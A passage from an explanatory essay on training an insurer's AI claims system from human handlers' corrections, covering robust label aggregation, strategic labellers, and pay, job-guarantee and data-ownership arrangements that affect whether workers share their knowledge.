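Voting is also expensive because several handlers have to review the same claim. In the examples so far, each draft went to only one. At five minutes a claim and $37 an hour, five opinions cost about $15, compared with $3 for one, so an insurer would probably pay for them only on a sample of difficult claims.

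A majority vote also treats everyone as equally skilled. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) points out that one expert will lose to a group of novices who all make the same mistake. An honest marine specialist could lose in the same way to eleven honest colleagues who have never handled a yacht claim.

### Working out whom to trust

It would be better to give more weight to more accurate people, but measuring accuracy seems to require the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this for patient records, where observers make errors and nobody knows the true answer. Their method has four steps:

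1. Guess the right answer to every claim, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and work out how often each handler gets each kind of answer wrong.
3. Guess again, giving each handler's vote a weight based on her estimated accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

With two possible answers, the weight is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the handler's estimated accuracy. Someone who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and someone who is right half the time gets zero. Someone who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.20, so her vote to refuse a claim counts as evidence for paying it, as strongly as a vote to pay from someone who is right 90% of the time.

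The table shows the results of applying a simplified version of the method to the five handlers, two of whom always answer wrongly, over many claims.

| Round | Estimated accuracy of the three honest handlers | Estimated accuracy of the other two | Guesses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | – | 51% |
| First reweighting | 71% | 49% | 90% |
| Second reweighting | 84% | 10% | 99% |
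| Third reweighting | 81% | 1% | 100% |

This worked because the first guess was right slightly more than half the time. If three of the five always answer wrongly, the majority is wrong on every claim. Those three then look perfect, while the two honest handlers seem to be right only 20% of the time. The method therefore reverses the honest votes and never corrects the error.

Raykar and colleagues developed a version for radiologists reading scans, where only a biopsy can show whether a growth is cancer. They assumed that each radiologist is equally accurate on every kind of case and makes mistakes independently of the others. They concede that neither assumption is quite true, since some radiologists are better at spotting certain growths and nearly all recognise an advanced cancer.

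The method's assumption that a handler is equally accurate on all claims is a problem for an insurer. The handler who let 40 wrong drafts through in 1,000 was right 96% of the time overall but on only 20% of the exceptions. Even with a perfect estimate of her overall accuracy, the method would give her judgments far too much weight on exceptions. The developer could run the method on the exceptions alone only if it already knew which claims they were.

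*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) allows dishonest raters to depart from the Dawid-Skene assumptions in any way. Its method requires more honest raters than the square of the number of possible answers, so a choice between paying and refusing needs at least five honest raters. In principle, an office of twelve handlers could cope with seven dishonest ones. But the method is designed to detect people whose answers don't fit the pattern of ordinary independent mistakes, and a careful saboteur could try to imitate that pattern.

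### Medians and trimmed means

Some corrections are amounts, which a developer would normally average. Suppose seven handlers estimate the cost of repairing the kitchen floor. Five are honest and write $570, $590, $600, $610 and $630. The other two write $1,200, the builder's price for the whole floor. The table also shows what happens if those two write $12,000 instead.

| Method | Two write $1,200 | Two write $12,000 |
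|---|---|---|
| Mean | $771 | $3,857 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | $726 | $2,886 |
| Trimmed mean, without the two highest and two lowest | $613 | $613 |
| Median | $610 | $610 |

A trimmed mean drops the same number of estimates from each end and averages the rest. It gives reliable protection only if the developer drops at least as many from each end as there are dishonest people, a number the developer has to guess. The median, or middle estimate, doesn't require that guess. It stays within the range of the honest estimates as long as no more than three of the seven handlers are dishonest, but four could set it to any value they liked.

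### Using a small trusted set

A developer can do more if it knows the right answers to even a few claims for certain. Suppose an engineer has established the right answers to 200 old claims. Handlers marked "refuse" on 30 of the 100 claims that the insurer should have paid, and "pay" on five of the 100 it should have refused.

*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) uses error rates like these to correct the training. The model predicts the right answer, and the error rates convert this into a prediction of what the handlers would have written. Training compares that second prediction with what they did write. If the model gives a 100% probability that a claim should be paid, the converted prediction still gives a 30% probability that a handler marked it as a refusal, so those labels no longer train the model to refuse.

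But this method uses one set of error rates for all claims with the same right answer. The burst-hose reversals in the earlier example were only 3% of all labels, so they would barely change these averaged rates, and the method would hardly correct them. The insurer would need trusted burst-hose claims and separate error rates for them.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) assumes nothing about how the bad data went wrong and allows most of the data to be bad. If half the data consistently supports one answer and half supports another, no method can tell from the data alone which half is good. It may still be possible to narrow the answer to a short list, because bad data that resembles the good data does little harm, and bad data that looks very different forms a separate cluster. If a fifth of the data is good, for example, there can be at most five separate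 clusters of that size, and one of them is the good data.

A few trusted cases are then enough to pick the right answer from the list. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so choosing from 64 candidates takes about twice as many trusted cases as choosing from eight. The candidates get less accurate as the honest share falls. When estimating an average, cutting that share from a quarter to a sixteenth roughly doubles the guaranteed margin of error. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that if every candidate is rough, the one chosen will be too.

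*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) gives a related guarantee for rules with a cut-off, such as calling a leak slow if it lasts more than a certain number of days. It shows that a developer can learn such rules with a little trusted data, even when most of the crowd is trying to mislead it.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies the same idea to people who rate other people's work. Reliable raters roughly agree with each other, so their ratings form a large cluster. The manager rates a few randomly chosen items herself and picks the cluster that agrees with her. If fewer than half the raters are reliable, she needs her own ratings, because a dishonest group could copy the reliable raters' pattern exactly but apply it to the wrong items.

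The number of items the manager has to rate doesn't grow with the total number of raters or items. In Steinhardt and colleagues' formula, it roughly quadruples if she halves the error she will tolerate. If the share of reliable raters halves, her work hardly changes, but each rater has to rate eight times as many items. She also has to rate her items after everyone else has finished, so that dishonest raters can't adapt to her ratings.

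### When workers know the rule

So far the dishonest people have ignored how the developer combines their answers. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that contributors who understand the rule can shape the outcome through the labels and comparisons they provide. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting.

Ordinary training on preferences isn't strategyproof, as a small example from Kleine Buening and colleagues shows. Suppose one handler cares only about how friendly a letter is and another only about how detailed it is. Letter A scores 0.5 on both. Letter B scores 0.75 for friendliness and zero for detail. If both handlers are honest, A is worth a total of 1 to them and B is worth 0.75, so the developer trains the system to write letters like A. But if the first handler pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes friendliness,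 A appears to be worth nothing to her. The totals are then 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the developer trains the system to write letters like B, which are worth 0.75 to her instead of 0.5.

The same trick explains why one person can do almost unlimited damage in the worst case. Suppose a third letter is nearly worthless to everyone but has wide margins, which nobody cares about. A handler who very slightly prefers this letter to the others can claim to care enormously about margins. The developer will then choose it over a letter that all the handler's colleagues value highly.

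Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with k labellers, any method that fully protects against such lies (a strategyproof method) may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total value. Their proof treats training as an election, in which each labeller is a voter and each way the system could behave is a candidate. If labellers can't gain by lying about their preferences, neither can the voters. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that when three or more candidates can win, the only such voting rule is to let one particular voter decide. Methods that involve chance have a little more freedom, but not enough to improve the result.

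Letting one person decide can turn out very badly. Suppose the handler who decides values letter A at 1 and letter B at 0.99, while her eleven colleagues value A at almost nothing and B at 1. She chooses A, which is worth about 1 in total, even though B is worth nearly 12.

The proof allows for any combination of preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result by restricting the preferences people can have and what the system can do. They assume that each person's opinion of a letter is a weighted sum of known features, such as friendliness and detail. Their "pessimistic median" method estimates a range of plausible weights for each labeller, because the exact weights are uncertain. It then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the behaviour that does best in the worst case.

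The median discourages exaggeration. If five handlers give friendliness weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3. The handler who wants 5 gains nothing by claiming 50, because the median stays at 3, and claiming less than 3 would move the median further from 5.

This method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating the weights can still let a labeller gain by lying. The most she can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so making four times as many halves the possible gain. Her comparisons must also cover everything the system might learn to do, not just its best behaviour. The result gets close to the best possible one only with many labellers who each make many comparisons.

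The hardest condition to meet in practice is that the system must be able to change each feature without affecting the others. Letters A and B don't meet it, because the insurer can get a friendlier letter only by giving up detail. Real letters have similar trade-offs, because adding detail usually makes a letter longer.

### Labellers who always choose what they prefer

In the standard model of preferences, people's choices are partly random. A handler who slightly prefers letter A might choose it 60% of the time, so she can exaggerate her preference by choosing it every time. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider decisive labellers, who always choose what they prefer. These labellers cannot exaggerate, and ordinary training on everyone's pooled choices becomes strategyproof.

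The trained system's overall effect is the same as if it picked a labeller at random for each question and followed her choice. If seven of twelve handlers prefer the more detailed letter, this is like writing that letter 58% of the time. The result assumes that the system gets the same mix of questions in use as in training, and that a fixed list of features captures what people value.

This is consistent with Kleine Buening and colleagues' findings, since both papers find that strategyproof methods can be very bad in the worst case. Picking people at random ignores how much they care, so the loss can be unlimited if most people mildly prefer one thing and a few desperately need another. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses when they tested the idea on real choices about kidney transplants, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. On the chatbot answers, though,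 some people would have been better off if the system had chosen at random.

### Giving more weight to people who turn out to be right

Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later, and the developer can use it to decide whose opinion should count more. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) ask each person for a probability rather than a choice. Everyone starts with the same weight, and in each round the developer multiplies a person's weight by 1 − α × e, where e is the person's average squared error and α sets how quickly errors reduce the weight.

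The squared error matters because a cruder rule can reward lying. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a platform that gives a worker a weight of 1 if her probability is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who believes something is 60% likely can expect a weight of 0.3 if she says so, but 0.6 if she says 80%. Under the squared rule, her expected error is 0.24 if she says 60% and 0.28 if she says 80%, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

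Suppose an insurer updates twelve handlers' weights every week for a year, with α set to about 0.21, as Hao and Duan recommend. A handler with an average squared error of 0.05 ends the year with 16 times the weight of one who averages 0.30. In Hao and Duan's simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had more than 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds.

The 2026 paper is about crowd workers who report things like traffic jams, which the platform can later check against road sensors. It covers three complications that an insurer would also face. A new worker who is more accurate can overtake established ones. The method still works if only one person answers in each round, though it learns more slowly. If the later check is wrong up to 5% of the time, a worker gains most by shifting her answer, but the best shift is at most five percentage points.

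Hao and Duan also prove that Dawid-Skene-type methods don't guarantee that honest answers are a worker's best strategy when workers want more weight. A worker can look reliable by siding with the majority, whatever she thinks.

### When most people leave out the same thing

Whether a rule produces honest answers depends on what people want. Taking the median makes honesty nearly the best strategy in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, where people want the system to suit their own tastes. But in Hao and Duan's 2024 model, people want influence, so the same kind of rule leads them all to report the same figure in the hope of being the median, even if nobody believes it.

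A threatened handler may want neither. She and her colleagues may want the system to keep failing on exceptions so that the insurer still needs them. A strategyproof method would give them no reason to hide this preference, and would then train the system to fail. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the labellers represent the people the system should serve, but twelve worried handlers don't represent the homeowners waiting for their money. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a developer should ask whether people's answers are genuine preferences before combining them. The same question applies to corrections that people make to protect their jobs.

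To see the effect of a shared interest, suppose all twelve handlers review the earlier batch of 1,000 drafts, in which the 50 exceptions are wrong. Everyone approves the routine drafts. Three handlers correct the exceptions, and the other nine approve them unchanged.

Every method that relies on agreement accepts the errors that the nine handlers leave uncorrected. A majority vote approves all 50. The Dawid-Skene method starts from that vote, so it rates the nine as perfect and the honest three as only 95% accurate, and gives the honest three less weight. If one of the exceptions is the kitchen floor, nine handlers accept $1,200 and three write $600. The median is $1,200, and so is the trimmed mean after the three highest and three lowest figures are dropped.

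The nine don't have to conspire, because their omissions will match if each leaves out whatever is easiest to omit unnoticed. An and Du list protection against realistic groups of strategic people as an unsolved problem. The result would be the same if the nine were honest and had never learned the rule. Agreement can show what most handlers are willing and able to say, but the insurer most needs the knowledge that only a few of them have.

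Methods for mostly untrusted data have a better chance, because the data still contain the three honest handlers' corrections. The developer could train one system on those handlers' answers and another on the majority's, and compare them on trusted exceptions. If one system gets 90% of exceptions right and the other 20%, five trusted exceptions would identify the better one about 99% of the time. As with planted claims, the developer would have to choose exceptions on purpose, because 100 random claims would contain only about five. If all twelve handlers keep quiet about the rule, neither system will learn it. The developer could then see from the trusted exceptions that both systems fail, but five may not be enough to teach either one the rule.

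Changing the weights over time also helps, because the weights then depend on outcomes instead of agreement. But a handler who is honest about routine claims can keep most of her influence and use it on the exceptions. Suppose she is as accurate as the better handler in the earlier example, except that she confidently gives the wrong answer on 4% of claims. Her average squared error rises from 0.05 to about 0.09, and after a year she still has about two-thirds of the weight of an honest colleague. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep separate weights for exceptions.

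### Where an outside reference can come from

To detect a shared omission, the insurer needs information that doesn't depend on the people who share the interest. It could come from trusted experts, from what happened after the claims were settled, or from raters with no stake in the outcome.

A retired handler or an independent engineer could supply trusted answers for a few dozen difficult claims. The method of Raykar and colleagues lets a developer set in advance how much it trusts someone, for example as if it had already seen her get 90 out of 100 claims right. The insurer's own managers know the business, but they are a more doubtful choice because they may want the system to look ready or to pay out less. Relying on their answers could replace the handlers' bias with the managers'.

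Real outcomes, such as final invoices and engineers' reports, are harder to manipulate, but they are often missing. If the insurer wrongly refuses a claim and the homeowner gives up, there may be no invoice and no complaint. The insurer could have someone inspect a random sample of refused claims. Hao and Duan's guarantee for imperfect checks also assumes that errors in the check are unrelated to what the workers reported, so it doesn't cover checks against a settlement figure that the handler typed into the file herself.

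Raters with no stake in the result are easy to find for general questions but hard to find for local ones. A contract rater who is one of thousands has little reason to protect jobs at one insurer. She can judge whether a letter's reasoning supports its decision, but she probably doesn't know which local builders pad their estimates. A homeowner may know that the builder replaced only half the floor, but she may also have a stake in the answer.

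Sometimes none of these is available. If only one handler understands marine claims, no colleague can check her answers and few outcomes will reveal what she left out. No method of combining answers can then recover the missing knowledge, so the insurer would have to give her a reason to share it.

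## Changing the incentive through pay, job guarantees and ownership of work data

An insurer can pay a claims handler for what she teaches the system, or reduce what she could lose by teaching it. Economists have worked out how large such a payment would have to be, and how pay would change if workers owned the records of their work. There is much less evidence from employers.

### A bonus for finishing the training

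Gans and Landry propose a completion bonus. Once the system has learned the job, the employer pays the worker the rent she would have earned without AI, which is $5,000 in the earlier example. This removes both the extra rent and the slowdown.

Without a bonus, she loses a job worth $10,000 more to her than unemployment when the training ends. With the bonus, she loses a job worth $5,000 more than unemployment and receives $5,000, so she is no worse off. The insurer's threat to fire her for idling is then as strong as it was before the AI arrived, so a rent of $5,000 is again enough to keep her working, and her wage stays at $10,250 a year instead of doubling. She also has no reason to obstruct the training, because she would be risking dismissal to delay something that no longer hurts her. The insurer can therefore train the system in eight months instead of two years.

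A smaller bonus solves part of the problem. The smallest rent that deters shirking is (c − mb)/(s − m), where b is the bonus, c the yearly cost of her effort, s the rate at which the insurer catches shirkers and m the training rate. With a bonus of $2,500 and a training rate of 1 a year, this rent is $7,500. With the same bonus, she would cooperate with training that takes at least 15 months on average, compared with two years without a bonus.

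The full bonus saves the insurer money by replacing about $10,250 in extra wages over a year of training with a single payment of $5,000. Gans and Landry point out that the worker then no longer gains from the AI. A union that understood the model might prefer slow training at a higher wage.

The bigger problem is that she may not believe the promise. Gans and Landry note that the firm gains by denying that a particular worker's cooperation completed the system. The insurer could say that the system is still in testing, or that it learned mostly from somebody else. If she thinks there is only an even chance that the insurer will pay, a promise of $5,000 is worth $2,500 to her, and she will obstruct any training that would take less than 15 months. Promising $10,000 would make up for her doubts, but it would also double what the insurer saves by not paying.

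The insurer could instead tie the payment to an event both sides can see, such as her job ending for any reason except misconduct, and have a third party hold the money. Nobody would then have to prove whose corrections mattered. California's Senate Bill 951, signed in September 2026, could also help. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), it requires employers to include information about AI in their advance notices of mass layoffs if AI wholly or substantially caused the job losses. An insurer that has given such a notice can't easily tell the same handlers that the system isn't finished.

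Amanda Kahlow, founder of the AI company 1mind, has suggested something similar. She would let employees receive their shares early if they build an agent that does everything they do, and does it better (quoted in Marr, 2025). But if the company decides what counts as "better", its employees have the same reason for doubt as the handler.

The bonus also has to be large enough to cover what the worker stands to lose. A month's earnings were enough for some football cutters in Sialkot, but they were keeping their jobs. If a handler will lose a job that is worth $40,000 more to her than the alternative, she needs a bonus of about $40,000.

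### Paying people for agreeing with each other

A completion bonus gives workers no reason to be careful with any particular claim. Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's, which gives them a reason to be careful even when nobody knows the right answer.

Suppose two handlers each review a batch of drafts, half of which deserve approval, and some drafts go to both. The insurer scores them by how often they agree on the same draft, minus how often one handler's answer on one draft matches the other's answer on a different draft. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of shared drafts (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%). Their answers on different drafts match 50% of the time by chance, so their score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Two handlers who approve everything score 1 − 1 = 0, because their answers always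 match, whether or not the drafts are the same.

Handlers who can talk to each other can exploit this rule. If they agree to approve every claim with an even reference number and refuse every claim with an odd one, they score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, nearly three times as much as honest handlers. Pairing handlers at random with strangers in other offices makes such an agreement harder to reach.

Once both handlers are withholding corrections, they may keep doing so even without an agreement, because a handler who becomes honest alone can score lower. Take the earlier batch of 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are exceptions that the system got wrong. If both handlers correct all 50, they score 0.095. If both correct only the same 10, they score 0.020, so they have a good reason to be honest together. But a handler who corrects all 50 while her colleague corrects only 10 scores 0.019, slightly less than if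 she had let the same 40 through.

The payments are also small. Suppose a handler can earn $1,000 a year this way, and her job is worth $40,000 more to her than the alternative. She would give up the $1,000 if that raised her chance of keeping the job by more than 2.5 percentage points. One of twelve handlers might be able to raise her chance that much, but one of 3,000 contractors could not. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to contractors, whose most likely fault is rushing. It doesn't work for the only handler who understands marine claims, because there is nobody to compare her with.

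### Promising people their jobs

A job guarantee removes the threat only if it covers the loss the worker fears. In Cullen and colleagues' bargaining model, the insurer keeps the handler but cuts her pay by $30,000 a year. A guarantee that didn't cover pay would leave her with the same reason to hold back. Courts sometimes protect pay themselves. *The Displacement Audit*, by techtensions, reports that a court in Hangzhou, China, ruled in April 2026 that an employer had no right to lower a man's pay just because AI had taken over his work.

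The length of the guarantee also matters, because the system keeps what it learned from a worker's corrections after the guarantee ends. Suppose a handler earns $10,000 a year more than she could elsewhere and expects to stay for ten years. A three-year guarantee protects $30,000 of that extra pay and leaves $70,000 at risk. People with such a guarantee might therefore still hold back corrections, so the test of motives described earlier, which uses a three-year guarantee, could miss some withholding.

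Some promises apply only to jobs lost because of AI. The publisher Future Plc agreed to "protection from layoffs due to AI", according to Digiday. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* reports that seven booksellers in Washington, D.C., won a three-year contract under which AI may enhance their work but can't replace or displace human labour. Employers can dispute whether AI caused a job loss. An insurer that has trained its system could, for example, blame job cuts on a bad year for storms. A promise of no compulsory layoffs for any reason costs more, but a handler can easily tell whether the insurer has kept it.

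A guarantee is also more credible if someone other than the employer can enforce it. The largest example is at the health company Kaiser Permanente, which reached an agreement on AI in 2025 with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, representing 62,000 workers. *AI and Technology* (Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, 2025) commits both sides to telling staff in good time about technology that affects their roles. In March 2026, the two sides also agreed to keep an older Employment and Income Security Agreement in force (Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, 2026). OFNHP (2026), one of the unions involved, told members that moving many key terms into local contracts would strengthen enforcement, because the union could file grievances over violations.

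Even with this framework, the two sides had difficulty agreeing. Kaiser Permanente (2026) describes two significant work stoppages before the unions ratified their contracts, including a five-week strike in California and Hawaii.

MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reports that researchers found front-line workers were more receptive to AI when the reassurance came from union representatives they knew personally. The agreement gives workers a say at every stage, from choosing problems to designing tools. But a say may not be enough to make workers feel secure in their jobs. In *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), workers in a financial-incentive group took a slightly more positive view of automation's effect on their own job security, while a worker-voice group showed no clear change.

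These results are about attitudes, and nobody has yet shown that people with a guarantee teach an AI system more than people without one. The randomised test is worth its cost because it would address that question.

Employers can also hire people specifically to teach the system. Sarah O'Connor's Straits Times column *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) describes how Ford rehired veteran engineers to train its underperforming automated quality systems. The engineers had already left the jobs they might have protected by withholding their knowledge. O'Connor also reports that at the investment firm Bridgewater, general-purpose models correctly picked out relevant information only about half the time, while a smaller model trained with the firm's own experts reached about 85%. A gain of that size could pay for a generous guarantee. But a trainer's job may also be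 short, as Carolina Perez Sands found.

### Who should own the records of work

Bonuses and guarantees leave the employer in control of the records. Cullen and colleagues compare this with three alternatives.

The first is a ban on training AI with work data. In their model, a ban means there is no AI at all, so workers keep their pay and have no reason to hide anything, but nobody gets AI's benefits. The ban they described to survey participants was milder, because developers could still hire people specifically to produce training data. In practice, insurers might just turn to data firms such as Mercor under such a ban.

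Under individual ownership, each worker decides whether her employer may train on her data, and at what price. If she and the employer can't agree, the employer has to leave her data out. She has no reason to hide what she knows, because the employer can't use her own records against her and better records can only raise their price.

A handler who sells alone gets less for her data because the insurer can use her colleagues' records instead. Suppose one handler's data would yield a system worth 8 to the insurer, and two handlers' data would yield one worth 10. Once either handler has sold, the other's data adds only 2. If they sell separately, they can therefore be paid for at most 4 of the value, and the insurer keeps at least 6. With equal bargaining power, they would get half of that 4, or 2 in total. If they sold together, the insurer would lose the whole 10 if they refused, so with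 the same bargaining power they would get 5.

The same thing can happen to wages. The table applies the model to a team of at least three equally skilled handlers who each produce $100,000 a year. The system copies the best handler, so the insurer could build it from any one person's data. The handlers and the insurer have equal bargaining power, and the table shows each handler's pay once everyone has revealed everything.

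| Who controls the data | Yearly pay if the system produces $60,000 per job | Yearly pay if it produces $120,000 per job | Reason to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer | $20,000 | $0 | Yes, unless a colleague has already shared the same knowledge |
| Nobody, because of a ban | $50,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Each worker separately | $20,000 | $0 | No |
| All the workers together | $50,000 | $60,000 | No |

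Individual ownership is worth nothing to these handlers, because the insurer can build the same system without any one of them. Cullen and colleagues prove that workers in this position are worse off than under a ban, even if they have all the bargaining power. In the first column, each would earn $40,000 instead of $100,000. This objection weakens as workers' knowledge overlaps less, so the only marine specialist could charge for nearly everything she adds.

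Collective ownership does best in the table because the insurer gets either everybody's data or nobody's. If the system is better than the handlers, they share the gain.

Workers mostly prefer individual ownership of work data, the arrangement that does poorly in the model. The text of the 2025 draft puts support for it at about 70%, although the chart shows 64%. By comparison, 46% liked each of the other two options, and 17% disliked collective ownership. The researchers asked these questions only of people who had watched the explanation of how AI learns from work data. About 69% would not take a pay cut to get a policy they liked, but nearly 10% would give up at least a tenth of their pay for individual ownership.

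According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the 2026 version of the paper also concludes that the option workers prefer is not the one that best protects them. But these workers may have understood that union members want different things, which the model leaves out by treating the union as one bargainer that cares about its members' total pay. Suppose the insurer offers each of twelve handlers $20,000 for the whole office's data. Seven are about to retire and would lose only $5,000 each from automation, while the other five would lose $100,000 each. The office votes seven to five to sell, and the group receives $240,000 but loses $535,000. A union could give more to those who lose more, but then every member has a reason to exaggerate her loss. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the value of members' data could cause significant friction.

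The model also includes only one employer and its workers. If the handlers refuse to sell, a real insurer may be able to hire contractors or buy a system trained by a rival's staff. A union in one office can't prevent that, though it could still control what only that office's staff know.

Both kinds of ownership depend on the employer being able to remove data later. Ekelhart and colleagues' work on tracing corrections suggests that removal gets harder at each stage of training, so a handler who says no after the insurer has built its first system may be too late.

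### Contracts and laws in late 2026

American employees rarely own their work data. Cullen and colleagues explain that US law generally gives them no explicit rights over it, and that state privacy laws often exclude employment data. Under the "work for hire" rule in copyright law, employers own the material that employees produce as part of their job. Congress wrote that rule with reports and designs in mind, long before records of mouse movements were useful.

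Performers have done the most to change this by contract. In 2023 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won terms that require studios to get actors' consent and pay them before using AI to replicate them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*. Fashion models in New York have had similar legal protection since June 2025. An agency needs separate written consent for a digital replica, and the consent must specify its purpose, pay and duration, according to allimpact's *Artificial intelligence from a union perspective*. A claims handler would find such protection harder to use, because it is much harder to prove that a system has copied someone's judgement than their face.

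Outside the performing arts, AAUP's *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding* (2026) includes a University of Michigan agreement that restricts the use of AI to reproduce librarians, archivists and curators or their work. More often, contracts deal with how employers introduce AI. Unionised workers at Microsoft have won the right to be notified when AI affects their work, and CWA counts 58 newsroom contracts that cover AI. Many of these contracts set up joint committees of staff and managers, according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. A committee could at least ask what happens to journalists' edits, but workers without a union have no such forum.

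As Xinhua describes them, the four workplace laws signed in California on 30 September 2026 would not stop an insurer from training AI on its handlers' edits either. Besides the rule on layoff notices, they bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, and they restrict AI surveillance that infers emotions and surveillance in workplace bathrooms. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the laws on dismissals and layoff notices because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

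Another measure in the same package bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). This could still affect the motives of Californian lawyers who correct an AI's briefs, because they have less reason to fear that it will take over their jobs as long as the law lasts.

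In Canadian law, De Stefano sees the most promise in constructive dismissal, which treats an employee as dismissed if the employer imposes a substantial change to the job. Requiring employees to train AI might count as such a change, but an employer can reply that their title, salary, hours and formal tasks are the same. In Europe, data-protection law limits the reuse of data for new purposes. The newsletter p4sc4l concludes that data-protection and human-rights law constrain the capture of workers' knowledge but do not clearly prohibit it.

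De Stefano wants employers to be required to bargain before they introduce such systems and while they develop them. He would also bar employers from reusing monitoring data to train AI without strong safeguards and a real say for workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, written with union partners, calls for American policymakers to strengthen collective bargaining. That would bring more workers closer to the collective option in the model and to the internal conflicts that come with that option.

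### Is withholding fair?

Employers have a reasonable claim to the records. The insurer supplies the customers, the claims and the software, and it pays for the hours in which a handler learns her trade. It has always been allowed to have new recruits learn by sitting beside experienced handlers. Many workers accept the employer's claim. In the comparison group of Cullen and colleagues' survey, half agreed that paying wages gives an employer the right to what people produce at work, including recordings of how they do it, and only 14% disagreed. Strong disagreement was more common among people who had seen the explanation of AI training, at about 11% compared with 6% in the comparison group.

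The workers reply that they agreed to a wage for settling claims before anyone mentioned using the records to train AI. De Stefano argues that the law should not presume that someone hired for a task has also agreed, for the same wage, to produce the data for automating it. On this view, a handler who keeps a rule of thumb to herself is declining to give away something her employer hasn't offered to buy. Employers bargain similarly when they don't tell staff which jobs they plan to cut.

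That argument works well for a handler who doesn't volunteer explanations her job never required. It is a poor defense for one who lets a wrongful refusal go out, because this harms the homeowner with the ruined floor, who has no part in the dispute. Distortion is even harder to justify, because the handler is deceiving an employer that relies on her word. Contractors also have a weaker case than employees. Katya, the writer who took work from Mercor, was selling exactly this knowledge and could have turned the project down, although she badly needed the money.

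An employee often can't refuse to provide these records. De Stefano warns that American employers may treat an individual's refusal as insubordination, and most can dismiss her for it. Quietly withholding information is easier to defend when refusing openly could get someone fired. If the insurer has explained what the records are for, offered to pay for them and let people refuse without being punished, a handler who takes the money and leaves out the hard part has little defence.
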